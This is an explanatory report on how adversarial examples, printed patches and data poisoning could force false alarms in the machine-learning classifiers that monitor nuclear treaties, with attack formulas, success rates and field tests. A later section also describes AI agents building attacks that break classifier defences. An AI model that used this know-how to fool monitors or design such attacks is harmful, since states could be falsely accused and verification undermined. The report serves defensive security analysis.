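# Adversarial examples and data poisoning that cause false alarms in AI treaty monitors

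## How classifiers monitor treaties, and what a forced false alarm is

A treaty monitor is a system for judging from sensor data whether a state is keeping an agreement. The simplest is a satellite photograph and a person who knows what to look for. Larger monitors draw on hundreds of instruments, and their operators increasingly use machine learning to sort the readings before an analyst sees them. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples. A classifier is a program that uses such rules to sort data into categories ("earthquake" or "explosion", "routine" or "worth checking").

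Classifiers make mistakes, and outsiders can cause some of them on purpose. An adversarial example is an input with changes computed to make a model give a wrong answer. Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from, or compares new cases with, so that it errs later. Either method might make a monitor miss a violation or produce an induced false positive, which is a false alarm that someone causes deliberately so that a state is accused of something it did not do.

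### What the monitors watch

Most practical experience with monitoring treaties comes from three groups of nuclear agreements, as classified in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Under the non-proliferation treaties, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declarations with measurements and surveillance cameras. The inspectors also look for undeclared sites, partly using tips from national intelligence agencies. The United States and Russia checked compliance with their limits on ready-to-use weapons using satellites and, under some treaties, on-site inspections. New START, which capped their warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). For the bans on nuclear testing, a worldwide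 sensor network monitors for explosions and samples the air.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each family. That finding covers only violations that the systems failed to detect, not how often they raised suspicion against a state that had done nothing wrong.

### One tremor, from the ground to an accusation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the network most likely to detect a tremor near an old nuclear test site. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had certified 293 of 321 planned monitoring stations by the end of 2025. Of these, 155 are seismic, 54 record infrasound (airborne sound too low to hear), 11 are hydroacoustic stations that record underwater sound, and 73 are radionuclide stations that collect radioactive material from the air. The first three types detect the energy that an explosion releases.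 The radionuclide stations detect particles and noble gases that escape from a nuclear blast, but background levels of radioactive xenon vary greatly around the world and can be mistaken for signs of a blast.

The readings travel to the organisation's data centre in Vienna in near real time, over satellite, cellular, Internet and land links. There, a program named NET-VISA uses Bayesian inference to work out which signals at which stations came from the same event, and where and when it happened. It compares possible lists of events by calculating how probable the recorded signals would be if exactly those events had occurred, given what is normal for the network. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) described deriving these background expectations, called priors, from about five to ten years of data and then using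 them for a year or longer.

In 2025 Working Group B, the body in which member states deal with verification, approved NET-VISA's output as the starting point for the analysts' work. NET-VISA only proposes events, a narrower task than finding nuclear tests. Analysts review these events to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The organisation passes data and bulletins to the signatory states "for their assessment", so governments decide whether a tremor amounts to a violation.

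In February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of having conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, its old test site. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that his colleague Christopher Yeaw put the magnitude at about 2.75. On 6 February, CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. Eleven days later, CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart. Both were far too small for the network to identify as a test, which requires a yield of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, so its data alone could not establish the cause with confidence. China called the accusation a pretext for resuming American tests, according to *Allegations of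 a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japanese research institute JIIA.

The dispute was about how to read two genuine tremors, and the published exchange involved no forged signal or classifier error. It matters here because the treaty's inspectors could not be sent to settle it. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, and the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, says that "the final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground", as quoted in Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. But inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. Until then, a state that faces a false accusation cannot clear itself by asking for the treaty's inspectors.

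### Cameras in nuclear plants, and pictures from orbit

In treaty monitoring, machine learning is most established in daily work with safeguards cameras, which watch for diversion of nuclear material between inspections. Automating the review of footage is attractive because most of it shows nothing happening. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* (2020) described the review as tedious and labour-intensive, but a scarcity of labelled examples held back attempts to automate it.

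By May 2026 inspectors of Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, were rolling out a tool that addresses both problems. It can cut the number of events that need close manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11, according to *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which built the tool. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. Each camera and area of interest gets its own model, made of a large pretrained vision network and a small classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer. The software chooses images for inspectors to label. IAEA staff are among the co-authors, and the team validated the tool at the inspectorates. Other work is more tentative. During a training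 exercise, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues tried out a toolkit for searching surveillance images with text prompts (*FatCat*, 2026).

People make the final decisions. Euratom inspectors control the outcome of the review. The IAEA workshop summary *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) says that AI already helps to review footage and rank open-source information, but cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state.

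Satellite imagery matters most where inspectors cannot go. In October 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was relying on it to follow activity at Iranian sites to which his inspectors lacked full access (Associated Press, *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*, 2025). It is less clear how much of that analysis uses classifiers. The participants in the IAEA workshop advised the agency to develop its own benchmarks for satellite image analysis, which suggests that in early 2025 it still could not adequately measure how well such models perform on safeguards tasks. Machine learning also looks less settled for the radionuclide stations than for the seismic ones. An invitation by Chi (2025), in *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, listed radionuclide stations among the technologies for a May 2026 meeting on possible improvements.

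Software in these systems is mostly used to choose what an analyst looks at first. An attacker who fools it therefore produces a false flag, an item wrongly placed in front of an analyst. The flag becomes a full false alarm only if the analyst, and then a government, accepts it.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A typical classifier gives each input *x* a score *s(x)*, say between 0 and 1, that rises with the model's confidence that the input shows what the operators are looking for. The operators choose a threshold *t*, and the system flags the input whenever *s(x)* ≥ *t*. A false positive, or false alarm, is a report of a violation that did not happen. A false negative, or miss, is a violation that the monitor fails to report.

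With the model fixed, lowering the threshold *t* catches more violations but also flags more innocent events. Safeguards practice leans towards avoiding missed violations. Slides from an IAEA technical meeting on AI list the need to penalise false negatives among the needs of surveillance software. A missed diversion of plutonium is far more serious than the loss of an hour of an inspector's time.

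The trade-off is worse when violations are rare. Suppose a monitor examines 100,000 events, of which 10 are violations. If it catches 99 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other events, it raises about 1,010 flags, of which only about 10, or roughly one in a hundred, are correct. This is normal even for a good classifier, so analysts have to check the flags. It also means that a false alarm forced by an attacker would be mixed in with about 1,000 ordinary errors.

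To force a false alarm, an attacker starts with an innocent input *x* whose score *s(x)* is below the threshold *t* and looks for a change *d* such that *s(x + d)* ≥ *t*. The change must raise the score by at least *t* − *s(x)*. Lowering the threshold to miss fewer violations reduces the increase needed, so it also makes false alarms easier to force, other things equal. An attacker who wants to hide a real violation must instead bring its score below the threshold, which is easier when the threshold is high.

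Engineers can measure how often a classifier raises false alarms and how often it misses violations, but these error rates don't determine where to set the threshold. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, and each number reflected how much remaining doubt that government would accept. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

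### Two ways in

An attacker can try to force an error by changing the model's input or the data used to train it. Adversarial examples take the first route, and the attack can be physical or digital. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene or the emitted signal, for instance by laying a printed pattern on a roof that a satellite will photograph, and has no access to the data after capture. In a digital attack, the attacker changes the recorded data at the station, on the link or in the archive. Digital changes can be very precise, but they require a break-in. Physical changes require only access to a place, but they have to work despite weather, viewing angle and sensor noise.

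Detectors mark objects in an image. A hiding attack makes a detector miss an object that is there, while a creation attack makes it report one that is not. Only a creation attack resembles a forced false alarm, so success at hiding aircraft from a detector is poor evidence that anyone could make it report a nonexistent missile launcher.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data or in the reference dataset, which holds the labelled examples of violations and innocent events that analysts and models use to judge new data. The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) treats it as a strategic weakness because governments rely on data and models they do not fully control, whereas a classic cyber operation usually requires access to a protected system. Some treaty monitors are more exposed than others. Euratom's inspectors label their own footage in a secure environment, so outsiders have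 little opportunity to tamper with it, but the system builds on a pretrained vision network that came from elsewhere. NET-VISA's priors average over years of station behaviour, so corrupting the record briefly would probably have little effect, though longer corruption would have more.

### Who would want a false alarm

A rival might force a false alarm so that another state takes the blame. The Lop Nur dispute shows how an accusation can be politically useful. Within days of the accusation, a pair of tremors from 2020 had become part of an argument over whether the United States should resume testing. But a rival seldom controls the ground where the supposed violation takes place, so it tends to rely on digital access or poisoned data.

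A state that wants to discredit the monitor is better placed, because it can act on its own territory. It can provoke an alarm about something harmless, then open the site to visitors, who will find no violation. After a few such episodes, other governments might discount a genuine alarm. The plan is risky, though, because suspicion falls first on the state itself.

The remaining motive is to swamp the analysts with false alarms so that they miss a real violation. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the People's Liberation Army is training troops to feed junk or poisoned data to an opponent's systems, to flood battlefield computers with noise and to make military AI "chase phantoms and miss the real threat." They write about war and give no sign that China has aimed such methods at treaty verification, but the same logic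 also applies there. If the inspectors' eleven events became several hundred again, the software would have saved them no work, and a real diversion could sit unnoticed in the queue.

Interfering with monitoring does not require sophisticated methods. In an earlier compliance report, quoted in The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the US State Department complained that China frequently blocked the flow of data from the test-ban stations on its territory. If true, this could hide an event but not fabricate one.

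### Who has raised the problem

In an early warning about satellite images, *Adversarial examples in remote sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers that could examine the same place several times, as a real monitor would. Their experiments were purely digital and concerned wrong labels for images, so they did not show that an attacker could hide an object on the ground or make a classifier detect one that isn't there.

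Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, brought the matter to the test-ban community itself. In an abstract for the organisation's science conference in September 2025, He (2025), in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, set out four threats to the AI analysis of satellite images for arms control:

- Data poisoning, as defined above.
- Model evasion, the usual security term for fooling a finished model with an altered input.
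- Data inference, in which an attacker learns about the training data from the model's behaviour.
- Model extraction, in which an attacker copies the model by studying its answers.

Poisoning and evasion can cause a false alarm directly. Inference and extraction cannot, but an attacker can use a stolen copy of the model to rehearse. The defence proposed by He includes control over data and models, more robust software, better-informed staff, and recovery plans. She does not distinguish between attacks that create false evidence of violations and attacks that conceal real ones. Her later article in *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) lists several works on camouflage and stealth materials, which are means of concealment.

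No documented case has turned up of anyone using adversarial examples or poisoned data against a working treaty monitor, either to invent a violation or to hide one. This is only weak evidence of safety. Safeguards footage is subject to strict sharing limits, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing an attack, and an inspector might miss one by dismissing a strange flag as a software error.

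## How an adversarial example is calculated and what the attacker must know

To force a false alarm, an attacker needs a change *d* that raises the score of an innocent input *x* above the alarm threshold. Finding *d* takes the same kind of calculation as training the model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model correctly labels a fixed set of examples. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the model gives the label the attacker wants.

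### The calculation

Let *f(x)* be the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels for an image *x*. The attacker measures how far the model is from the desired answer with a loss function, usually *L* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the desired label. If the model gives "violation" a probability of 5 per cent, the loss is about 3.0. At 95 per cent it is about 0.05. The attacker's problem is then to

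minimise *L(f(x + d), "violation")* over *d*, with |*dᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

The limit *ε* keeps the change small enough to escape notice, and another condition keeps every pixel of *x + d* within the range that an image file can hold. *Adversarial examples in remote sensing* describes an older version, in which the attacker instead looks for the smallest *d* that makes the model give the chosen label.

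To solve the problem, the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises or falls as that pixel gets brighter. Standard training software can produce this, so anyone with a copy of the model can get it easily. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full limit in the direction that lowers the loss:

*d* = −*ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L(f(x), "violation")*).

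The method uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, not its size. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, changing a pixel by less than the limit would have no benefit.

A neural network is not linear, so the gradient at *x* is reliable only close to *x*. The repeated form of the attack therefore takes smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the limit. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a single step caused an image classifier to make errors on 49.2 per cent of 1,000 photographs, while ten steps, each a tenth of the size, caused errors on 99.6 per cent.

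A monitor that copes well with ordinary sensor noise may still be easy to attack, because random changes to an image do far less harm than calculated changes of similar size. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) reports attacks on six models that compare two satellite images of the same place and map what has changed. Its main measure counts a changed pixel as correct only if the model both finds the change and names it properly. Repeated gradient steps lowered this score by 85 to 91 per cent without moving any pixel value by more than 2 levels out of 255. Random noise within the same limit lowered it by at most 0.05 per cent, although the noise was typically only a quarter of the limit.

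### Ten thousand small changes

A simple linear model shows why tiny changes can have such an effect. Suppose a classifier takes an image of 100 × 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total *z*. It converts *z* into a probability of "violation", 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Suppose an innocent image has a *z* of −3, which gives a probability of about 5 per cent.

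The weights have an average absolute value of 0.03. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, about five levels out of 255, brightening those with positive weights and darkening those with negative ones. Each change raises *z* by 0.0006 on average, so all 10,000 together raise it by 6, from −3 to +3. The probability of "violation" becomes 95 per cent.

If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be 0.06 instead of 6, and the probability would stay at about 5 per cent.

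Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the alarm threshold. With a limit of 2 levels out of 255, the attacker could raise *z* by only about 2.4, giving a probability of 34 per cent. That would trigger an alarm set at 30 per cent but not one set at 50 per cent.

An attacker who controls only part of the scene must change each pixel more. If the attacker controls 4 per cent of the pixels and they have average weight, each must change by 0.5, or half the range from black to white. With 1 per cent, the same shift is impossible because each pixel would have to change by more than the full range. This is why attackers who work on the ground use conspicuous printed patches instead of faint changes across the whole image.

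### A false alarm needs a particular error

Causing a false alarm is a targeted attack, meaning that the attacker wants one specific wrong answer. A targeted attacker minimises the loss for the chosen label, while an untargeted attacker maximises the loss for the correct label and accepts whatever error results (Zarras et al., 2025, *Testing the limits*).

If a classifier has only two labels, "violation" and "innocent", any error on an innocent image is a false alarm, so targeted and untargeted attacks on that image have the same goal. With more labels, an untargeted attack can succeed without causing a false alarm, for example by making the model mistake a farm for a warehouse. Success rates for untargeted attacks can therefore make forging a violation look easier than it is.

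*Adversarial examples in remote sensing* reports both rates for the same attacks. The researchers had full knowledge of the classifier, which had 63 land-use categories. They used 66 sequences of satellite images, each with at least eight views of one place. For each attack, they digitally placed an opaque square, 30 to 50 metres wide on the ground, over the centre of the scene and optimised its colours to make the classifier output one of four labels, such as "hospital" or "crop field".

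The 50-metre square designed on a single view made the classifier give the chosen label in 19.2 per cent of cases and any wrong label in 50.8 per cent. Designing it on four views raised these rates to 53.1 and 67.3 per cent. The 30-metre square was less effective, producing the chosen label in 11.9 per cent of cases when designed on one view and 31.3 per cent when designed on four.

These rates cover whole sequences, including the views used in the design. If they count individual views, as seems likely, one design view could produce a rate of up to 12.5 per cent, and the smallest square designed on one view did no better than that. Four design views could produce a rate of up to 50 per cent, so those views may account for much of the improvement. The experiment shows that an attacker can make a classifier report a hospital where there is none, which is closer to inventing an object than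 to hiding one. It is weak evidence that the trick works on views the attacker has never seen.

Yu and colleagues measured invented changes and hidden ones separately. Their attack was digital and untargeted, and used full knowledge of the model. Under attack, the models marked between 3.9 and 67.4 per cent of unchanged pixels as changed, depending on the model and image set. Those figures include false changes that the models would have reported without the attack. The attack also hid between 1.8 and 44.3 per cent of the real changes that the models had previously found. It did not aim specifically to invent changes, so an attack that did might invent more.

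An attack is less effective when the forger can alter only one image of a pair. When Yu and colleagues changed only the later image, their main score fell by 53 to 70 per cent, compared with 85 to 90 per cent when they changed both. The one-image case matters for treaty monitoring because the earlier image may already be in an archive that the attacker cannot reach.

### One success in thirty looks

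Treaty monitors usually observe the same place many times, which makes hiding harder than forging. Suppose a satellite photographs a site 30 times and a single detection raises an alarm. A forger needs to fool the classifier only once, but a state hiding something must fool it every time. With a 95 per cent chance of success per image, the state would get through all 30 with a probability of 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent.

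A forger needs only one image to trigger a false alarm. With an independent 5 per cent chance of success on each of 30 images, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. A hider must avoid detection in all 30 images, and would need to succeed on more than 99 per cent of individual images to have the same overall chance.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues calculated that a vehicle with a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection in each frame of a video would still be identified once every 3.3 seconds. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They did not examine attacks that create false detections, which are more likely to succeed when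 repeated over many frames.

The figure of 79 per cent assumes that each image is an independent trial, which is doubtful because the same model processes the same pattern every time. If the pattern fails for a lasting reason, such as a mismatch with the model, it will fail on every pass. If all 30 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of a false alarm stays at 5 per cent. The real value probably lies between 5 and 79 per cent.

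An example from the satellite study suggests that a patch's effect can vary between passes. A patch on a helipad made the classifier label the scene "office building" in one view, but in the next, similar view the classifier correctly labeled it a helipad. The images were not perfectly aligned, so the patch had shifted slightly. Such small differences can make an attack succeed or fail.

Independence matters less when the attacker can alter recorded data, because the attacker can pick the image whose score is already closest to the threshold instead of waiting for a favorable pass.

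Ordinary errors accumulate in the same way. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent images has a 26 per cent chance of flagging an innocent site at least once in 30 independent images. Operators therefore have a reason to require several matching detections before they raise an alarm, even without an attacker.

### Tests on safeguards images

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has tried such attacks on images of the kinds of object that interest nuclear inspectors. *Deep Deception* (Farley, Gastelum and Shead, 2022) describes a model that detects hyperboloid cooling towers, the tall, narrow-waisted type found at many power stations, in pictures. After nearly imperceptible changes to the pictures, the model stopped detecting the tower in one and falsely detected a tower in another.

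The researchers used Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model score a wrong label above the right one. They changed only the images, not the trained model. A forger would want the model to report a cooling tower that isn't there, since a cooling tower can be a sign of a reactor. The slides show this error on example pictures, so it is possible, but they don't establish how often an attacker could cause it.

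In a second Sandia test, described in a report also called *Deep Deception*, Farley and Katinas used the same method on pictures of cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, against a highly accurate model and with changes that people could not see. It also worked on images with more than one object of interest.

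The pictures came from a collection called Limbo. According to *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, by Gastelum, Shead and Marshall, it combines real and computer-generated images because openly available examples are rare. The 100 per cent rate counts all misclassified images and does not separate false detections of cylinders from missed ones.

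Both Sandia tests were digital. To repeat them against a working safeguards system, an attacker would need access to the recorded footage and enough knowledge of the model to calculate the changes. Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a Fourier transform check that can detect such changes.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacks described so far have mostly been white-box, meaning the attacker has a full copy of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. Zarras et al. also describe a grey-box attack, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of network or the kind of training data.

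An attacker without a copy of the model can sometimes send it many inputs and use its answers to work out which changes help fool it. That is difficult with a treaty monitor, because its answers go to analysts and not to the public. The attacker might learn of a success only months later, through a diplomatic complaint. The more practical method is transfer, in which the attacker builds a stand-in model, called a surrogate, calculates an adversarial example on it and hopes the example also fools the real model.

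Zhang and colleagues tested how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and it classified 73 per cent of them correctly. They then attacked it with the single-step gradient method at five levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, training data and architecture | 8% |
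| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

The network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers. An attacker with no knowledge of the model did almost as much damage as one with full knowledge. Blurring the attacker's own training images raised the model's accuracy only to 20 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten categories.

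The test dates from 2022, used small pictures and simple networks, and counted errors of any kind. Newer experiments show larger gaps. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the ten-step attack fooled its own surrogate on 99.6 per cent of images but fooled seven other undefended networks on only 7.5 to 36.5 per cent. The single-step attack was weaker on the surrogate but did better on all seven. Repeated steps seem to fit the change too closely to the peculiarities of one model. The RAND researchers used a single step, which may partly explain why their attacks transferred so well.

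Better methods close much of the gap. One that retrains the surrogate fooled all seven networks on at least 75 per cent of images. Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label, are less dependable. Wang and colleagues compared nine targeted methods from one family, giving them 300 steps instead of ten. Success on the seven other networks ranged from 0.9 to 93.6 per cent. Against four of five defended models, eight of the nine methods succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. A forger might therefore have a fair chance against an undefended monitor, but even modest protection could make a specific false report much harder to produce.

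On satellite images, Yu and colleagues found a still wider gap. Their attacks lowered the main score by an average of 88.11 per cent on the model used to design them, but by only 4.43 per cent on other models. They limited the change to each pixel to an eighth of what Wang and colleagues allowed. The largest drop on another model, 26.59 per cent, occurred when both models used the same type of encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Yu and colleagues warn against treating weak transfer as security, because they did not try stronger surrogates or methods designed to improve transfer.

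*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers 60 programs for spotting AI-generated images and 3,540 pairings of surrogate and target. It also found that attacks transferred better between similar models, in this case those that shared a backbone (the main feature-extracting network) or training data. Even when attacks transferred poorly on average across many pairings, a particular pairing could work well. Keeping a model's details secret therefore doesn't make it robust, since an attacker might happen to choose a good surrogate.

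The Euratom camera software is an intermediate case because it builds on a pretrained network from elsewhere. If that network is public and an attacker can identify it, the attacker already has most of a surrogate model.

Even then, a transfer attack is not guaranteed to succeed (*Contract And Conquer*, 2026), and the attacker usually cannot test it on the real monitor first. Someone who breaks into an archive to plant an altered image may fail to cause a false alarm and still leave traces of the break-in.

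### AI agents that design attacks

Designing an attack used to require a specialist, but AI agents can now do part of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to break 75 defences of image classifiers without human help. One agent broke 75 per cent of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13 per cent of those taken from real research code. The best result on the research code, from a different model, was 21 per cent. These results date from early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

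In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining and tuning known techniques. The algorithms targeted language models, so the result does not directly measure the risk to image classifiers, but it suggests that attackers will need less expertise. Lack of information about the monitor is still an obstacle, because an agent that cannot obtain the monitor's weights has to work from a surrogate model, as a human attacker would.

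## Printed patterns against cameras in the air and in orbit

An attacker who cannot access a monitor's stored images has to change what the camera photographs. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that covers one part of the scene. This is hard because the attacker must finish the pattern before the camera takes the photograph, and cannot choose the camera's height or angle, or the weather.

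### Designing a pattern for photographs not yet taken

The usual solution, called expectation over transformation, is to simulate many photographs and optimise the pattern for its average effect across them. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used it to hide cars from a car detector. They worked through these steps:

1. They photographed a street and a car park from above and ran the detector on the pictures to find the cars.
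2. They filled a digital patch with random colours.
3. They pasted the patch on or around each car in a picture at roughly its real size, turned it by up to 20 degrees, and randomly changed its brightness, contrast and noise to imitate sunlight and printing errors.
4. They ran the detector on the altered picture and calculated a loss.
5. They used the gradient of the loss to adjust the patch's colours, left the detector unchanged, and repeated the process on other pictures.

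The loss for a patch *P* was

*L(P)* = max *S* + 0.01 · *NPS(P)* + 2.5 · *TV(P)*.

*S* is the set of objectness scores in the altered picture. Each score is the detector's confidence that a box in the picture contains an object, so the first term pushes down the strongest detection. *NPS*, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel of the patch is from the nearest colour a printer can make. *TV*, or total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. It penalises fine speckle, which printers reproduce badly and distant cameras blur away.

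Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight of the smoothness penalty in digital tests of a similar hiding patch. Without the penalty, the patch lowered objectness scores by 33 per cent on average. With a weight of 1 the reduction was 81 per cent, and with a weight of 40 it fell to 47 per cent because the pattern had become almost a single colour.

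Both teams got weaker patches when they added artificial snow, rain and fog during the design stage, even in tests on pictures with artificial weather. Woo and Lee suggest that the weather effects pulled the design in inconsistent directions from one step to the next.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured which colours could be printed instead of relying on a generic list. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46 per cent less vivid than requested. Restricting the design to the measured colours made the attack stronger against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, and weaker against some models of other types. The full set of physical constraints weakened the attack more. In one matched comparison, which used a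 1.2 m decal to hide vehicles in simulated aerial images, the success rate fell from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent.

A printed pattern also works less reliably when it must suit many vehicles and heights. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated photographs, and every decal hid the vehicle in its own photograph. A single printable decal they designed for many vehicles and heights succeeded on only 42 per cent of the same photographs. An attacker who prints a pattern needs this general kind, while one who alters a stored image has to fool the model only on that image. Success rates from digital attacks on single images are therefore a poor guide to how well a printed pattern will work.

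### How much detail reaches the camera

Distance limits how much of a printed pattern a camera can record. Shrestha and colleagues express the limit as

*r* = *Rg*/*s*,

where *R* is the number of texels (the dots that make up the pattern) across one side of the panel, *s* is the length of that side in metres, and *g* is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. The result, *r*, is the number of texels, counted in one direction, that fall within one pixel. The camera averages them together, so detail finer than a pixel is lost.

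Their decal had 256 texels across 2 m, and they designed it for a camera with 0.056 m of ground per pixel, so about 7 texels fall across each pixel (*r* ≈ 7). However finely the attacker prints the pattern, the decal is only about 36 pixels wide (2/0.056) in the image.

Satellite images are coarser. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained one of the detectors in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* on satellite images with 0.3 m of ground per pixel. At that resolution, *r* rises to about 38 and the 2 m panel spans less than 7 pixels. A pattern that needs 30 pixels to work would have to be 9 m wide, several times the width of a lorry.

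Even 30 pixels may be too few. Shrestha and colleagues simulated a camera looking almost straight down at their 2 m decal from different heights, and tested the decal against a model they had used to design it. The table gives their success rates and the decal's width in pixels, calculated from the simulated camera's focal length. The last column gives the width of a pattern that would span as many pixels in a satellite image with 0.3 m per pixel.

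| Camera height | Decal width in the image | Success at hiding the vehicle | Equivalent pattern seen from orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 47–75 pixels | 69.1% | 14–22 m |
| 30–40 m | 36–47 pixels | 18.2% | 11–14 m |
| 40–50 m | 28–36 pixels | 6.7% | 9–11 m |
| 50–63 m | 23–28 pixels | 3.6% | 7–9 m |

A 9 m pattern would fall in the rows where the decal almost always failed. The rates are rough, since each row covers 55 to 68 cases and the test used three vehicles, but the decline is steep. The decal's success rate also fell as the camera tilted, from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. These results are for hiding vehicles, and a pattern meant to cause a false alarm might need more or fewer pixels.

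### Field tests of hiding

Du and colleagues tested their patches outdoors on three cars. They printed sheets of 1.19 by 0.84 m for car roofs, and strips 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide to lay on the ground around three sides of a car. They filmed the cars from a building, at a height of about 40 m, and from a drone at 60 m, and compared the detector's average objectness scores with and without the patches. The scores fell by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the type of patch.

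The conditions favoured the attackers, who had a full copy of the detector and designed each patch on photographs of the street or car park where they tested it. A detector can still report a car after a patch lowers its score. A car that starts at 0.9 and loses a quarter of its score still has about 0.68, which is above a threshold of 0.5. In one example, though, two cars that had scored above 0.9 fell to 0.315 and 0.396, which would have hidden them at that threshold.

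Some of the effect probably did not come from the optimised pattern. The team did not test randomly coloured patches outdoors, but in their digital tests such patches lowered the scores by 22 to 51 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues made this comparison systematically in simulation against four object detectors. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success came from putting any decal of that size on the vehicle, and the optimised pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points.

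Woo and Lee's paper is not a second field test, because its results for printed patterns are the same as those of Du and colleagues. The scores for the cars match to the third decimal place, the numbers of video frames are identical, and Woo and Lee cite the earlier paper for them. In their own digital experiments, strips pasted into images around the car lowered objectness scores by 85.5 per cent, more than roof patches did. In the outdoor data, the strips lowered scores by only 25 per cent for one car and 57 per cent for another, and roof patches generally did better. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, which is harder to keep constant in a street than on a screen.

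RAND's researchers had much less success in the Californian desert. Hartnett and colleagues give the fullest account, and Zhang and colleagues describe what is almost certainly the same test. Both reports have a drone filming a Jeep Wrangler at a remote desert site and detectors trained on the same three image collections, and they share several authors. They should therefore count as one experiment.

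The team attached printed patches 1.2 m wide to the Jeep's roof, laid others on the ground along its route, and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). The patches had worked very well in digital tests, where a small one reduced one detector's mean average precision, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, from 0.45 to 0.19 and a larger one reduced it to zero. In the drone footage, Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues report that at low altitude the patches slightly impaired the models' ability to locate the Jeep, but that this effect disappeared above about 100 feet (30 m).

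That height is consistent with the patch's estimated size in pixels. If the drone's camera had the same field of view as Shrestha and colleagues' simulated camera, the patch would have been about 43 pixels wide at 100 feet and 11 at 400 feet.

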